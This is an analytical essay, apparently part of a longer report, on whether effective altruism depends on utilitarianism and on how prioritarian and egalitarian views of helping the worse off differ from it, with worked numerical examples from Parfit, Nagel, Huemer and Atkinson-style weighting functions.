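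Karnofsky (2022), in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, argued that it is dangerous to maximise anything without being sure that it is the right thing to maximise, and that effective altruists are trying to maximise something they can neither define nor measure. He urged them to keep adding pluralism and moderation, and credited the good judgement of individual members, more than the movement's ideas, with having prevented disasters. After the collapse of Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, he told Vox, in *How to reform effective altruism after SBF*, that doing the most good possible is "a good idea in moderation", and that people can do a huge amount of good while being basically normal in most respects. Utilitarians could agree with nearly all of this, because if single-minded maximisers tend to cause disasters, the utilitarian principle itself implies that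 people should not be single-minded. His warnings amount to a denial of utilitarianism only when combined with his rejection of impartiality.

*Doing good best isn't the EA ideal*, a reply to the essay, disputes his description of the movement. It starts from MacAskill's definition and concludes that effective altruism doesn't require maximising, and that in many places the community has done real damage by acting as though it did. The definition contains the word "maximize", but applies it to a given unit of resources, so a person can follow it completely with five per cent of their income and ignore it for the rest.

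MacAskill's own denial of July 2022 rests on uncertainty between moral theories. A bet that Cowen described in the interview is a good test of whether this is more than a change of label. It had a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world, including its whole future, and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. If the world's value is 1, the bet's expected value is 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, so someone who maximises expected total well-being should take it. Bankman-Fried, who openly accepted Bentham's utilitarianism, had told Cowen that he would. MacAskill declined, saying that he would need much better odds because he gives weight to many moral views. Cowen then offered him a 90 per cent chance of doubling and a 10 per cent chance of destruction, but repeated 200 times, which would leave the world about one chance in 1.4 billion of surviving. MacAskill did not claim that his approach solved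 this problem, but it had still led him to refuse a bet that a committed utilitarian accepted.

In other respects he is close to the classical theory. He told Cowen that the arguments for hedonism as a theory of well-being are "very strong", so his reason for not being a utilitarian isn't that he values things besides well-being. He didn't distance himself from aggregation in that conversation either. He thinks that anyone who prefers saving ten lives to saving one should still prefer saving the larger number as the numbers grow.

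Moral constraints come up mostly in career advice. In a 2017 article, Todd and MacAskill advised against jobs that do great harm, even for people who would give away their pay, and named factory farming, weapons development, and marketing for products such as cigarettes. They argued that donations probably could not make up for the harm, and added that some of these jobs might also be "morally impermissible for non-consequentialist reasons". A utilitarian could give the first reason, but the second makes sense only to someone who at least takes constraints seriously. Since they wrote only that the jobs "might" be impermissible, Todd and MacAskill did not firmly reject consequentialism. MacAskill told Mounk in 2025 that people who earn money to give it away should avoid anything "seriously common-sense unethical" that inflicts a lot of harm, which fits both utilitarianism and a view that includes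 constraints.

Statements about options are just as hard to interpret. MacAskill told Mounk that he would find investment banking alienating and that people who feel as he does should not go into it, but that those who thrive in such jobs should consider giving away half their income or more. Alexander writes that anyone who tried to give 100 per cent of their time and money "would go crazy". If the only reason for these limits is that exhausted or miserable people achieve less, the reason is utilitarian. To believe in an option, a person has to think it permissible to keep something even when giving it up would do more good in the long run, after accounting for burnout. Todd's statement that there are no moral demands at all implies that effective altruism as such permits this, though he was not describing all his moral beliefs.

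Alexander doesn't belong among the deniers, although readers sometimes put him there. In Astral Codex Ten's *Less Utilitarian Than Thou* he calls "utilitarian or consequentialist" a fair description of his outlook, but argues that he is less willing than most people to break moral rules for the greater good. He opposes or doubts several things that many non-utilitarians accept, such as banning hateful speech, bending the truth to prevent a panic, and shaming people who are on the wrong side of an issue. The blog Nintil's *The Ethics of Scott Alexander* describes a decade of his writing as utilitarian in theory but not in practice. A utilitarian who thinks that rules against lying and bullying generally have good results would behave much as he does.

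None of these statements mentions extra weight for the worst off, the reason most relevant to this report. MacAskill mentions prioritarianism as a view that other effective altruists may hold, but doesn't adopt it. Toby Ord, who founded the giving pledge organisation Giving What We Can with him, reportedly doesn't call himself a utilitarian either. Before the movement had its present name, Ord was thinking about a "positive ethics" that would keep utilitarianism's concern for distant suffering but not its narrow set of values or extreme demands. But he criticises prioritarianism, and published a purported counterexample to it in 2015. People who say they are effective altruists but not utilitarians because they care more about the worst off therefore can't cite the movement's best-known figures as sharing that reason.

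Singer is a utilitarian but doesn't ask others to become one. His 1972 essay on the drowning child starts from the principle that people ought to prevent something bad when they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He explained that doing something wrong in itself could count as such a sacrifice, which leaves room for constraints. For readers who found the principle too strong, he also offered a weaker version that requires them to act only when they would sacrifice nothing morally significant, as when they would only muddy their shoes. Chappell's beneficentrists can easily accept the weaker version.

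### What the surveys found

These statements come from a few prominent men. The EA Survey, an online questionnaire for members of the movement, gives some idea of what the rest think. Of the roughly 1,800 people who took part in 2017, over half leaned towards utilitarianism, 12 per cent favoured some other form of consequentialism, and fewer than 4 per cent chose deontology, the family of theories on which some acts are wrong whatever their results. Of the roughly 2,500 who took part in 2019, about 70 per cent leaned towards utilitarianism, and about 81 per cent favoured some form of consequentialism.

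The increase is probably smaller than it looks. Almost a third of respondents in 2017 gave none of the three reported answers, either because they chose something else, such as virtue ethics, or because they expressed no view. More than three quarters of the rest were utilitarians, so a difference in how the organisers treated undecided people could account for most of the change. Both figures are much higher than is usual among professional philosophers. When the 2009 PhilPapers survey asked them a similar question, only about a quarter accepted or leaned towards consequentialism of any kind.

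The EA Survey is voluntary, and people deeply involved in the movement are more likely to hear of it and finish it. If they are also more likely to be utilitarians, the share of utilitarians among everyone who gives to GiveWell's charities is lower than the survey found. The survey does show that many effective altruists are not utilitarians. It can't show whether their position is consistent, since a person may sincerely hold two beliefs that conflict. A 70 per cent utilitarian majority also doesn't show that effective altruism requires utilitarianism, just as a vegetarian majority in a cycling club wouldn't show that cycling requires a vegetarian diet.

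The utilitarian majority may also influence how other members give. Members often rely on one another's research, and researchers who assume that benefits should simply be added up may choose measures and priorities to match. A donor who rejects utilitarianism but follows their recommendations without checking may end up giving as a utilitarian would.

The answers are also too coarse to identify prioritarians. Prioritarians who accept consequentialism belong among the 12 per cent who chose a non-utilitarian form of it in 2017, together with egalitarians and people who value beauty or knowledge for their own sake. Those who believe in constraints might have chosen deontology. Some people who give the worst off extra weight probably chose "utilitarian", either because they see the weight as a detail or because they confuse it with the fact that a dollar does more for a poor person than for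 a rich one.

People who hardly differ can also choose different labels. MacAskill argues for utilitarianism in seminars and has helped to write a textbook on it, but doesn't call himself a utilitarian. Alexander does, though he is stricter about ordinary moral rules than most of his critics. MacAskill told Cowen that when he acts on common-sense morality, it is always unclear whether he is doing so as a sophisticated consequentialist or as a pluralist. If a moral philosopher can't always tell which theory he is acting on, a questionnaire answer is weak evidence of anyone's deeper principles.

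### Measuring the parts separately

Psychologists have tried to do better by asking about particular judgements. For years many of them called people utilitarian if they approved of killing one person to save five in an imagined emergency. Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues found that people who approve of such killings are not especially generous to distant strangers, though one would expect utilitarians to be. In 2018 they published the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures the two attitudes separately by asking respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 7.

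Five of the statements measure impartial beneficence. They include the claims that people should care equally about everyone on the planet, that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need when it could greatly help others, and that failing to help is as bad as actively harming. The other four measure instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people for a greater good, and include the claim that it may be right to torture an innocent person to find a bomb that would kill hundreds. Among ordinary respondents, the two scores were only weakly related. People high in impartial beneficence tended to show more empathic concern, while people high in instrumental harm tended to score higher on measures of psychopathy.

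A thorough utilitarian should score high on both parts. Someone who accepts beneficentrism but also believes in constraints should score high on the first and low on the second. On this scale, such a person differs from Bankman-Fried's kind of utilitarian almost as much as from someone who doesn't care about strangers at all. The scale doesn't fit the movement's own account of itself perfectly, however, because several of the statements about beneficence concern duty. A follower of Todd's version could give away half their income but get a lower score for disagreeing that it is wrong for people to keep money they don't need. Lucius Caviola and colleagues studied effective altruists with two other scales, one for willingness to make sacrifices for distant others and another for preferring the most effective way of helping. The two traits were only weakly related among the general public, while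 effective altruists tended to score high on both. These scales were not designed to measure willingness to harm, so one would expect high scores from utilitarian and non-utilitarian members alike.

None of the nine Oxford statements mentions how well off the recipients are, so a prioritarian who accepts instrumental harm can give each one the same rating as a utilitarian. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to add questions about equal gains in well-being for people who are not equally well off.

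## Prioritarianism and egalitarianism as rivals to utilitarianism

In 1977, the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined in *The Justification of Equality* that he had two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful handicap. The family could move to an expensive city, where the second child would get special medical treatment and schooling, or to a pleasant suburb, where the first child, who loved sports and nature, would thrive. Nagel stipulated that the first child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the second would from the city, because treatment would make the second child less miserable but not happy. He still thought it more urgent to help the second child, though he allowed that other considerations might outweigh the urgency.

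Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, put the case into numbers, on a scale where each unit is an equal benefit whoever receives it.

| | First child | Second child | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the city | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Move to the suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 | 16 |

A utilitarian compares 34 with 30 and moves to the suburb, where the first child gains five units and the second loses only one.

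An egalitarian considers the gap between the children's well-being as well as the sum. Moving to the city is better in one respect, because it narrows the gap by six units, and worse in another, because it reduces the sum by four. The egalitarian has to judge whether the smaller gap is worth the loss. Nagel thought it could be, and called moving to the city "an egalitarian decision".

A prioritarian gives the second child's gain extra weight because it starts from 9 while the first child's starts from 20, not because of the gap between them. The prioritarian chooses the city if the one unit that lifts the second child from 9 to 10 counts for more than the five units that lift the first from 20 to 25. That requires giving fairly heavy extra weight to the worse off, and a prioritarian who gives them less would choose the suburb.

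### Equality or priority

Few philosophers had separated the egalitarian's reason for helping the worse off from the prioritarian's before Parfit gave the Lindley Lecture at the University of Kansas in 1991. An egalitarian wants to bring the worse off closer to other people, while a prioritarian thinks that their needs matter more. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the published text of the lecture, Parfit explained that people at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, what he called the Priority View gives extra weight to people because they are at a low level, whether or not anybody else is at a higher one.

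Removing the healthy sibling from Nagel's story can show which view someone holds. For a prioritarian, raising the handicapped child from 9 to 10 matters just as much as before. An egalitarian no longer has a special reason to do it, since there is no gap to close. Parfit suspected that Nagel would find helping the child just as urgent, in which case Nagel was using the language of equality to express a belief in priority.

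Equality can't sensibly be a person's only value, because it would be perfectly achieved if everyone were equally wretched. Egalitarians therefore need a second principle, that it is better for people to be better off. Prioritarians need only one principle, because the claim that benefits matter more when they go to worse-off people already includes the claim that benefits are good.

To isolate the belief in equality, Parfit described a Divided World in which the Atlantic has not yet been crossed and neither half of humanity knows that the other exists. Half the people have a well-being level of 100 and half are at 200. Utilitarians don't think it would be better if everyone were at 140, because the average would fall from 150 to 140. People who do think it would be better can't appeal to envy or domination, since the two halves never meet. They have to think either that the inequality is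 bad in itself or that a gain of 40 for people at 100 matters more than a loss of 60 for people at 200.

### Levelling down

Suppose that half of a population is blind, and a disaster then blinds the other half. The disaster helps nobody, but it removes an inequality, so if inequality is bad in itself, the disaster makes the world better in one respect. According to the Levelling Down Objection, which Parfit named, the disaster makes the world better in no respect. Egalitarians can reply that the harm to the sighted far outweighs the gain in equality, but this still treats the equality as a gain. Prioritarians avoid the objection because, on their view, there is nothing good about a loss to one person that benefits nobody else.

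Some egalitarians, whom Parfit called moderates, hold that levelling down always makes things worse on balance. They can still give equality substantial weight. For example, they can think that an outcome with half the people at 100 and half at 200 is better than one with everybody at 100, but that half at 70 and half at 200 is worse than everybody at 100, even though the better-off half gains more than three times as much as the other half loses. Parfit (2012) denied that such moderation answers the levelling down objection, because a theory's overall verdicts can be acceptable even if its account of which facts make an outcome better is implausible. Other egalitarians claim only that people ought to distribute things equally, not that inequality makes the world worse. They escape the objection, but they also have no complaint about the Divided World, where nobody has done anything wrong.

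In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin accepts the implication that others find absurd, that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where half are. He thinks this because undeserved inequality is unfair and unfairness is bad, although he would never blind anybody to bring that world about. He thinks the objection gets its force from a principle he calls the Slogan, that one situation can be worse than another, even in a single respect, only if it is worse for somebody, and better only if it is better for somebody.

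Temkin offers two main kinds of counterexample to the Slogan. One comes from Parfit's work on future people. A woman can conceive a child now whose life will be barely worth living, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will be happy. It seems better to wait, yet if she doesn't, nobody is worse off than they might have been. The other concerns desert. It seems bad if the most evil murderers fare better than the most benign saints, even if preventing this would make no one better off.

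Marc Ramsay defends the Slogan by arguing that freedom, rights and virtue matter because of what they do for people, but that equality of outcome doesn't matter in this way. The philosopher Nils Holtug replies to the case of the two children with a wider version of the principle, under which a happy child benefits from existing. Waiting is then better for someone, but levelling down is still better for nobody. Parfit didn't think that the objection needed the Slogan. He found it harder to believe that blinding the sighted is good in any way than to believe any general principle that would explain why it isn't. That seems right, but the objection then rests on a direct judgement about such cases, which Temkin doesn't share. Parfit said that the objection had great force but was not decisive.

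### The two formulas

Parfit didn't state the Priority View as a formula, but later philosophers and economists settled on one. Where the utilitarian score of an outcome x is the plain sum w₁(x) + w₂(x) + … + wₙ(x), the prioritarian score is

g(w₁(x)) + g(w₂(x)) + … + g(wₙ(x)),

where g, the transformation function, is strictly increasing and strictly concave. "Increasing" means that more well-being for anyone always adds value. "Concave" means that the curve bends over, so that each further unit adds less value than the one before.

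The square root is a simple example of such a function. In the earlier choice, Ann, Ben and Cal are at 8, 4 and 3 in outcome A, and all three are at 5 in outcome D. Both outcomes have a utilitarian score of 15. With the square root, A scores 2.83 + 2 + 1.73 = 6.56 and D scores 3 × 2.24 = 6.71, so D is better on this measure. In Nagel's case the square root still puts the suburb ahead, by 8.00 to 7.63, while a more sharply curved function, such as −1/w, puts the city narrowly ahead.

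Prioritarianism is a family of views, one for each concave function g. All of them assume that people can measure well-being independently of g, which the philosopher John Broome doubts.

### Three conditions

The best argument that extra weight for the worse off should take the form of a sum starts from general conditions on how to rank outcomes. Suppose the ranking is welfarist and impartial, an outcome is better whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and the same people exist in every outcome. Three more conditions then separate the main views.

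The first is the Pigou-Dalton principle, that moving a fixed amount of well-being from a better-off to a worse-off person, without reversing their positions, makes the outcome better. If Ann passes two of her units to Cal, (8, 4, 3) becomes (6, 4, 5), which is an improvement according to the principle. For a utilitarian, the two outcomes are equally good.

The second is separability, meaning that the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on the well-being of people the choice does not affect. Ben has 4 units whether or not Ann's units go to Cal, so if (6, 4, 5) is better than (8, 4, 3), then (6, 40, 5) must be better than (8, 40, 3).

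Continuity requires that if one outcome is better than another, it remains better after a small enough change in people's levels. Suppose that (1, 9) is better than (1, 7). Then there must be some amount, perhaps a thousandth of a unit, that both people in the first outcome could lose and the first outcome would still be better.

Any ranking that meets all three conditions must be prioritarian, as Matthew Adler and Holtug explain in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. The reasoning is roughly as follows. Continuity ensures that a single numerical score can represent the ranking. If there are at least three people, separability requires that score to be a sum of terms, one for each person. Impartiality makes every term the same function, g. Since it is better for someone to be better off, g is increasing. The Pigou-Dalton principle requires the score to rise when two people at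 different levels of well-being both move to the average of those levels, so g is concave.

Utilitarianism satisfies separability and continuity and violates only the Pigou-Dalton principle. If we replace that principle with the rule that, when two people's interests conflict and nobody else is affected, the better outcome is always the one with the larger gain, the only possible ranking is the utilitarian one. So in choices without risk, utilitarians and prioritarians disagree only about whether equal gains matter equally when they go to people who are unequally well off.

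### Other ways to favour the worse off

People who reject utilitarianism for the sake of the worse off can give up one of the other conditions instead of becoming prioritarians.

| View | Pigou-Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | no | yes | yes |
| Prioritarianism | yes | yes | yes |
| Leximin | yes | yes | no |
| Rank-weighted views | yes | no | yes |
| Sufficiency view | only below the threshold | yes | no |

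Leximin ranks outcomes by the level of the worst-off person. If the worst off are tied, it compares the second-worst off, and so on. It ranks (1, 9) above (1, 7) because 9 is more than 7. But if both people in the first outcome lose a thousandth of a unit, the worst-off person is at 0.999 rather than 1 and the ranking reverses, so leximin fails continuity.

Leximin is troubling because it gives the worst off absolute priority. Adler and Holtug imagine people who all have the same serious chronic illness, one of whom, Darsh, also gets tension headaches. A pill can either keep Darsh's headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everyone else of the illness. Leximin would give the pill to Darsh, even if there were thousands of others. Nagel thought that the simplest view of this sort was "not especially plausible". John Rawls's principle that social inequalities must benefit the worst-off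 group also gives them absolute priority, but Rawls meant it for a society's basic institutions, not for choices such as who gets a pill.

Rank-weighted views, which economists call generalised Gini views, give each person a weight based on his or her rank from worst off to best off. With three people, the weights might be 3 for the worst off, 2 for the middle person and 1 for the best off. These views don't give anyone absolute priority, but they violate separability because a person's weight depends on how many others are worse off.

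On the sufficiency view, what matters most is that everyone has enough. In one version, any gain to people below a threshold takes absolute priority over gains to people above it, and above the threshold well-being just adds up. If the threshold is 10, then (30, 20) and (25, 25) are equally good, contrary to the Pigou-Dalton principle. The philosopher Roger Crisp puts the threshold at the point where we stop feeling compassion, since nobody pities the rich for having less than the super-rich. Holtug replies with a case in which a drug could let half the population live for 300 good years and the other half for 100, or let everyone live for 200. Sharing the drug equally seems better, even though 100 good years is already a great deal. The case counts against any threshold that people living 100 good years have reached. The threshold could still be higher, but the higher it is, the more people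 the sufficiency view must count as not having enough.

### Ancient Egyptians and distant planets

Rank-weighted views are the closest rivals to prioritarianism, so the choice between them depends largely on separability. The main argument for separability comes from Parfit's objection to the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being. On that view, whether it is good to have a child today could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because a moderately happy child would raise a low average and lower a high one. Parfit thought it absurd that Egyptology could be relevant to the decision to have children.

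Adler and Holtug show that the same problem arises when the number of people is fixed. Able and Baker are alive now, and someone can leave them at 50 and 100 or move them to 54 and 90. A third person, Rick, lived in ancient Egypt. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the scores are as follows.

| | Able 50, Baker 100 | Able 54, Baker 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Rick had a level of 70 | 390 | 392 |
| Rick had a level of 10 | 230 | 228 |

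It is better to help Able if Rick's life went fairly well, and better to leave things as they are if it went badly. Able and Baker are the same in both cases, and nobody can do anything for Rick. How his life went matters only because it determines whether Able is the worst off of the three or the second-worst off. On a view that satisfies separability, anyone deciding between the two options can ignore him.

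Temkin thinks that relations to distant people can matter. Suppose that space travellers can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants would benefit from it. He believes that the travellers should be willing to sacrifice more if those inhabitants are the worst off in the universe than if they are the best off, even if their absolute level and the benefit to them are the same. Prioritarians can agree that there is a difference, because when the inhabitants are the best off, it is a pity that the asteroid can't go to a poorer planet. But that is a reason to regret the limits of the choice, and it doesn't make the benefit less valuable.

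Egalitarians must therefore either accept that Rick's life may be relevant to Able's claim or limit their concern to members of one society. Neither option is absurd, but the second makes it hard for them to object to the Divided World.

### Total well-being minus inequality

An egalitarian who values both equality and well-being might score an outcome by taking the total and subtracting an amount for inequality. Surprisingly, every prioritarian ranking can also take this form. The result, known as the decomposition theorem, is that any impartial, welfarist ranking that satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle and continuity is equivalent to ranking outcomes by

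w₁(x) + w₂(x) + … + wₙ(x) − I(x),

where I is some measure of inequality.

For a prioritarian ranking, I is easy to construct. The first step is to find the level that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution. With the square root, Ann, Ben and Cal's levels of 8, 4 and 3 in outcome A are as good as 4.78 each, which is a total of about 14.35. The actual total is 15, so the unequal distribution in effect wastes 0.65 of a unit, which is I. The score is the total minus I, or 14.35. In outcome D, where everyone is at 5, nothing is wasted and the score is 15. Outcome E, with levels of 9, 5 and 2, has a total of 16, loses 1.26 and scores 14.74. The order is D, E, A, the same as when the square roots are added up.

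So someone could believe that inequality is bad in itself, measure it this way, and always agree with a prioritarian about which of two outcomes is better, but not about why. The egalitarian thinks E is worse than D because its extra well-being doesn't make up for the inequality. The prioritarian thinks E is worse because the units Cal lacks are worth more than the extra units Ann has. This difference is also why the Levelling Down Objection applies only to the egalitarian. If Ann fell from 8 to 5 in outcome A and nobody gained, both would think the change was for the worse, but only the egalitarian would think it was better in one respect.

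Most egalitarians also have no reason to measure inequality in a way that matches a prioritarian ranking. Many would measure it by the gaps between people or by their ranks, and so will sometimes disagree with prioritarians about outcomes, as in the case of Able and Baker. This difference may never affect a donor's choice between two clinics. It matters more when a donation can raise or lower the people it affects relative to a large group the donor can't reach.

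### Arguments for priority

Parfit's case for priority starts by distinguishing the size of a benefit from its moral importance. Once people make this distinction, many find that the same gain seems more important when it goes to someone worse off.

In *Prioritarianism*, the philosopher Richard Arneson gives a deliberately trivial example. Dolores has been mentally ill and often homeless for most of her life, and her lifetime well-being is 800. Felicity is rich, accomplished and loved, with a lifetime well-being of 10,000. Someone has a bowl of gelato to give away. Felicity would get three units of well-being from it and Dolores only one, because sweet things hurt her bad teeth and she would probably drop some of it. Arneson thinks Dolores should get it. The example is useful because the usual reason for giving to the poor, that they benefit more, here favors giving to Felicity.

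Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a utilitarian blogger, explains such reactions away in *Egalitarianism Is False*, a newsletter post that also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post argues that nearly everything people have experience of becomes less valuable the more of it they have, as with bananas, where the first is very good but the fiftieth is worthless. People notice this pattern and wrongly extend it to well-being, which they don't directly experience in units. The blogger adds that people on the left are much more likely than others to favour equality, and that prioritarians who reject egalitarianism must explain why so many people find it attractive, which will probably undermine their own view too.

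The point about bananas is a good reason to distrust quick reactions to numbers such as 800 and 10,000. The last point is weaker, because prioritarians can explain egalitarian intuitions without giving up their own view. Parfit observed that what helps the worse off usually also reduces inequality, so people seldom had to ask which of the two they cared about. On this account, people who say they value equality are often responding to the importance of helping the badly off and misdescribing it.

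Two other arguments try to do more than appeal to reactions. Holtug holds that moral value belongs to compounds, each made up of an increase in someone's well-being and the level at which it occurs. The larger the increase and the lower the level, the greater the value. When Ann passes two units to Cal, the same amount of well-being ends up at a lower level, so value increases. This account makes clear what prioritarians value without mentioning inequality. But it gives utilitarians no independent reason to include the level in the compound.

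Adler starts from people's claims. A person has a claim to whichever of two outcomes is better for them, and no claim if they would fare equally well in both. When only two people have claims and the claims conflict, the outcome supported by the stronger claim is better. Suppose Iris is better off than Juan, and some well-being could be transferred from her to him without reversing their positions. She would lose as much as he would gain, so if only the size of the difference mattered, their claims would be equally strong. If their levels of well-being matter at all, Juan's claim must be stronger, and the transfer is an improvement. Adler also uses the framework to support separability. Juan's claim depends on how he fares in the two outcomes, and it is hard to see why people unaffected by the choice should make it stronger or weaker.

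A utilitarian will reject the assumption that levels matter. Adler's framework doesn't prove this assumption, but it explains, without assuming that inequality is in any way bad, why levels must favour the worse off if they matter.

Prioritarians face a further difficulty in measuring how well off people are. Parfit distinguished giving priority to people who are worse off in their lives as a whole from giving it to those who are worse off at the time. The standard formula uses whole lives. Bentham's Bulldog finds it bizarre that, on this formula, the value of spending ten minutes enjoying a cake depends on whether the eater will be happy at 83, or was happy in dreams now forgotten. A prioritarian can answer that the cake is just as good for the eater in either case, and that the rest of the eater's life affects only how much that benefit matters morally, for instance compared with a benefit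 to someone else.

### Huemer's argument

The post's main objection that doesn't involve risk comes from the philosopher Michael Huemer. In *Against Equality and Priority* (2012), he asks readers to compare three imaginary worlds.

| World | Who exists | Total, in millions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one million people at 101 | 101 | 101 |
| A+ | the same million at 102, and another million at 1 | 103 | 51.5 |
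| B | the same two million as in A+, all at 50 | 100 | 50 |

A life at level 1 is just worth living. The argument has three premises:

1. A+ is better than A. The people in A would be better off in A+, and the extra million have lives that they would be glad to have.
2. A is better than B. It has a greater total and a higher average, and there is no inequality in either world.
3. If one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

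It follows that A+ is better than B. But A+ and B contain the same people, and in a move from A+ to B, the better-off million would lose 52 units each and the worse-off million would gain 49 units each. Unless they give the worse off almost no extra weight, prioritarians must think that B is better. Most egalitarians will think so too. If the premises are true, both views are wrong.

Someone who simply extends the prioritarian formula to populations of different sizes will reject the second premise. Using the square root, with populations counted in millions, A scores 10.05, A+ scores 11.10 and B scores 14.14. Huemer thinks this reply begs the question because it relies on the view he is arguing against. The second premise seems plausible to people who haven't taken a side, and he finds that it agrees with every other major theory of how to compare populations.

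Prioritarians can also refuse to extend the formula. Parfit came to think that the Priority View doesn't apply when different people would exist in different outcomes, and that such cases need other principles. This isn't enough to answer Huemer, because A+ and B contain the same people. Anyone who thinks B is better than A+ and keeps the third premise must still reject one of the other two.

Some versions of prioritarianism reject the first premise. If a world's score is the average of its transformed levels, A scores 10.05, B 7.07 and A+ 5.55. This implies that A+ is worse than A, although everyone in A would be better off in A+ and the newcomers have lives worth living. Another version holds that a new life improves the world only if it is above some critical level. If that level is 25, each person's score is reduced by the square root of 25, and A again comes first and A+ last. Bentham's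 Bulldog replies that the argument still works if the worst-off people in A+ are slightly above the critical level. But that change removes some of the wide agreement that made the second premise persuasive. With 25 units added to every life, B has two million people at 75, for a total of 150 million, while A has one million at 126. A no longer has the greater total, so utilitarians who rank worlds by their totals will now prefer B.

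A more general reply is that Huemer uses two comparisons between populations of different sizes to reach a conclusion about a fixed group of people. He admits that questions about such comparisons are "notoriously puzzling", and that an egalitarian could reasonably give them little weight when judging ordinary cases. Someone who is confident that B is better than A+ can therefore treat the argument as evidence that one of the first two premises is false. Huemer would answer that people disagree about equality along political lines, whereas almost everyone accepts his premises when considering them on their own. That gives prioritarians a reason to be less confident, but it doesn't oblige them to trust a principle about how many people should exist over a judgement about how to treat people who exist either way.

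Those who do apply the formula to populations of every size must rank B above A. They must also accept that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than ten billion very happy people even if its total well-being were smaller, because so much of that well-being would be at low levels, where it counts most. Adler and Holtug call this the Super-repugnant Conclusion. Utilitarians who accept the original repugnant conclusion prefer the enormous population only when its total well-being is larger.

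## How much extra weight prioritarians give, and whether that is a small change

Huemer's argument does not work against a prioritarian who gives the worse off almost no extra weight, but such a person would agree with utilitarians about nearly every choice. A lot therefore depends on how much extra weight prioritarians give. Some utilitarians regard prioritarianism as a slight variation on their own view. In a 2019 book about health care, Torbjörn Tännsjö presents it as "a possible amendment to utilitarianism". He considers utilitarianism, egalitarianism and absolute priority for the worst off the three most promising theories of how to distribute benefits, and classifies prioritarianism under utilitarianism. *Near Utilitarian Alternatives*, a chapter of the textbook by Chappell, MacAskill and Meissner, describes views that change one part of utilitarianism as "close cousins" of the theory,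 and calls the difference that priority makes "subtle".

People who call the change small usually point to how much of utilitarianism stays the same. Prioritarians can keep consequentialism, they do keep welfarism and impartiality, and they still add up one number for each person. Adler and Norheim, who defend prioritarianism, present this as an advantage in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, a 2022 volume on government policy. Policy analysts can still give every outcome a score and ignore everyone a policy doesn't affect. They give up only utilitarianism's indifference to how well-being is distributed.

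Counting shared premises doesn't show that two views are close, however. Someone who thought that outcomes were better the less well-being they contained could also accept consequentialism, welfarism and impartiality, and would disagree with utilitarians about almost everything. A better argument, from the textbook chapter, is that the two views seldom conflict in practice. They conflict most when someone could greatly benefit the very well off by doing a smaller harm to the badly off. According to the chapter, such cases are rare because it is usually much easier to raise the well-being of people who have little. A footnote makes an exception for "extreme priority", which could lead people to spend a lot of resources on tiny gains for those who are hardest to help. So even those who defend the claim that the change is small don't apply it to every prioritarian.

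### What the weights imply

Economists often use a family of transformation functions named after Anthony Atkinson, who introduced it in 1970 to measure income inequality. Applied to well-being, it is

g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

or the logarithm of w when γ is 1. The weight on a small gain to someone at level w is the slope of this curve, w^(−γ). If γ is 0, every gain counts the same and the view is utilitarian. As γ grows, the view approaches leximin, which gives the worst off absolute priority.

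A small gain to a person at level 10 counts 4^γ times as much as the same gain to a person at level 40. The table gives this ratio for several values of γ, along with the verdict on Nagel's family, who can move to the city (levels 20 and 10) or the suburb (25 and 9). The last column gives the gain to a person at level 90 that would be as valuable as a one-unit gain to a person at level 9.

| γ | Weight at 10 relative to 40 | Better move for Nagel's family | Gain at 90 that balances one unit at 9 |
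|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | suburb | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | suburb | 3.1 |
| 1 | 4 | suburb | 10 |
| 1.5 | 8 | suburb | 38 |
| 2 | 16 | city | no gain is large enough |

A prioritarian with a γ of 1 counts a unit at level 10 four times as heavily as a unit at level 40, which most people would not call a small change. Yet this prioritarian still agrees with the utilitarian about Nagel's family, the case Parfit used to introduce the Priority View. Prioritarians favor the city only when γ is above about 1.88, which makes a unit at level 10 count more than 13 times as much as one at level 40.

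The main alternative to Atkinson's family, the Kolm-Pollak family, gives a similar result. In this family g(w) is −e^(−βw), and each step up the scale reduces the weight by the same proportion. The city is then better only if a unit at 10 counts about 42 times as much as a unit at 40. With either family, the first child gains five units from the suburb while the second loses one, so the city is better only if the weight falls by a factor of about five between two fairly close levels. A weight that falls this fast must differ far more between levels as far apart as 10 and 40.

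When γ is above 1, there is also a limit to how much any one person's gains can count. With a γ of 2, someone at level w contributes −1/w to the score. Raising a person from 9 to 10 adds 1/90. Someone at 90 contributes −1/90, and that contribution stays below zero however much the person's life improves, so the gain is always less than 1/90. A single unit for the person at 9 therefore outweighs any improvement in the life of the person at 90. Improvements in several lives can still outweigh it together. Three people going from 90 to 180 would add 1/60, which is more than 1/90. At a γ of 1.88, the single unit for the person at 9 outweighs any improvement in the life of any one person above about 140.

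Prioritarians who use Atkinson's functions with mild weights therefore have to accept, as utilitarians do, that Nagel's second child should lose out. To conclude that the family should move to the city, they need weights so steep that, in a comparison of two people, even an unlimited gain to the better off can count for less than a small gain to the worse off, which no utilitarian would accept.

All these figures depend on where the scale starts. Parfit's numbers were only an illustration, and if every level in Nagel's case were 100 units higher, the gains and losses would be the same but γ would have to exceed 14 for the city to be the better choice. Knowing that someone has a γ of 2 is therefore of little use without knowing the levels of the people being compared. Atkinson's functions respond to ratios between levels, so they need a meaningful zero, such as the level at which life is just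 worth living. In *Setting Health-Care Priorities*, a reply to critics of his book, Tännsjö (2021) admits that he has little to say about how to find that level. The Kolm-Pollak functions avoid the problem because adding the same amount to everyone's level never changes how they rank outcomes, but the meaning of β depends on the size of the unit.

### How steep people's weights are

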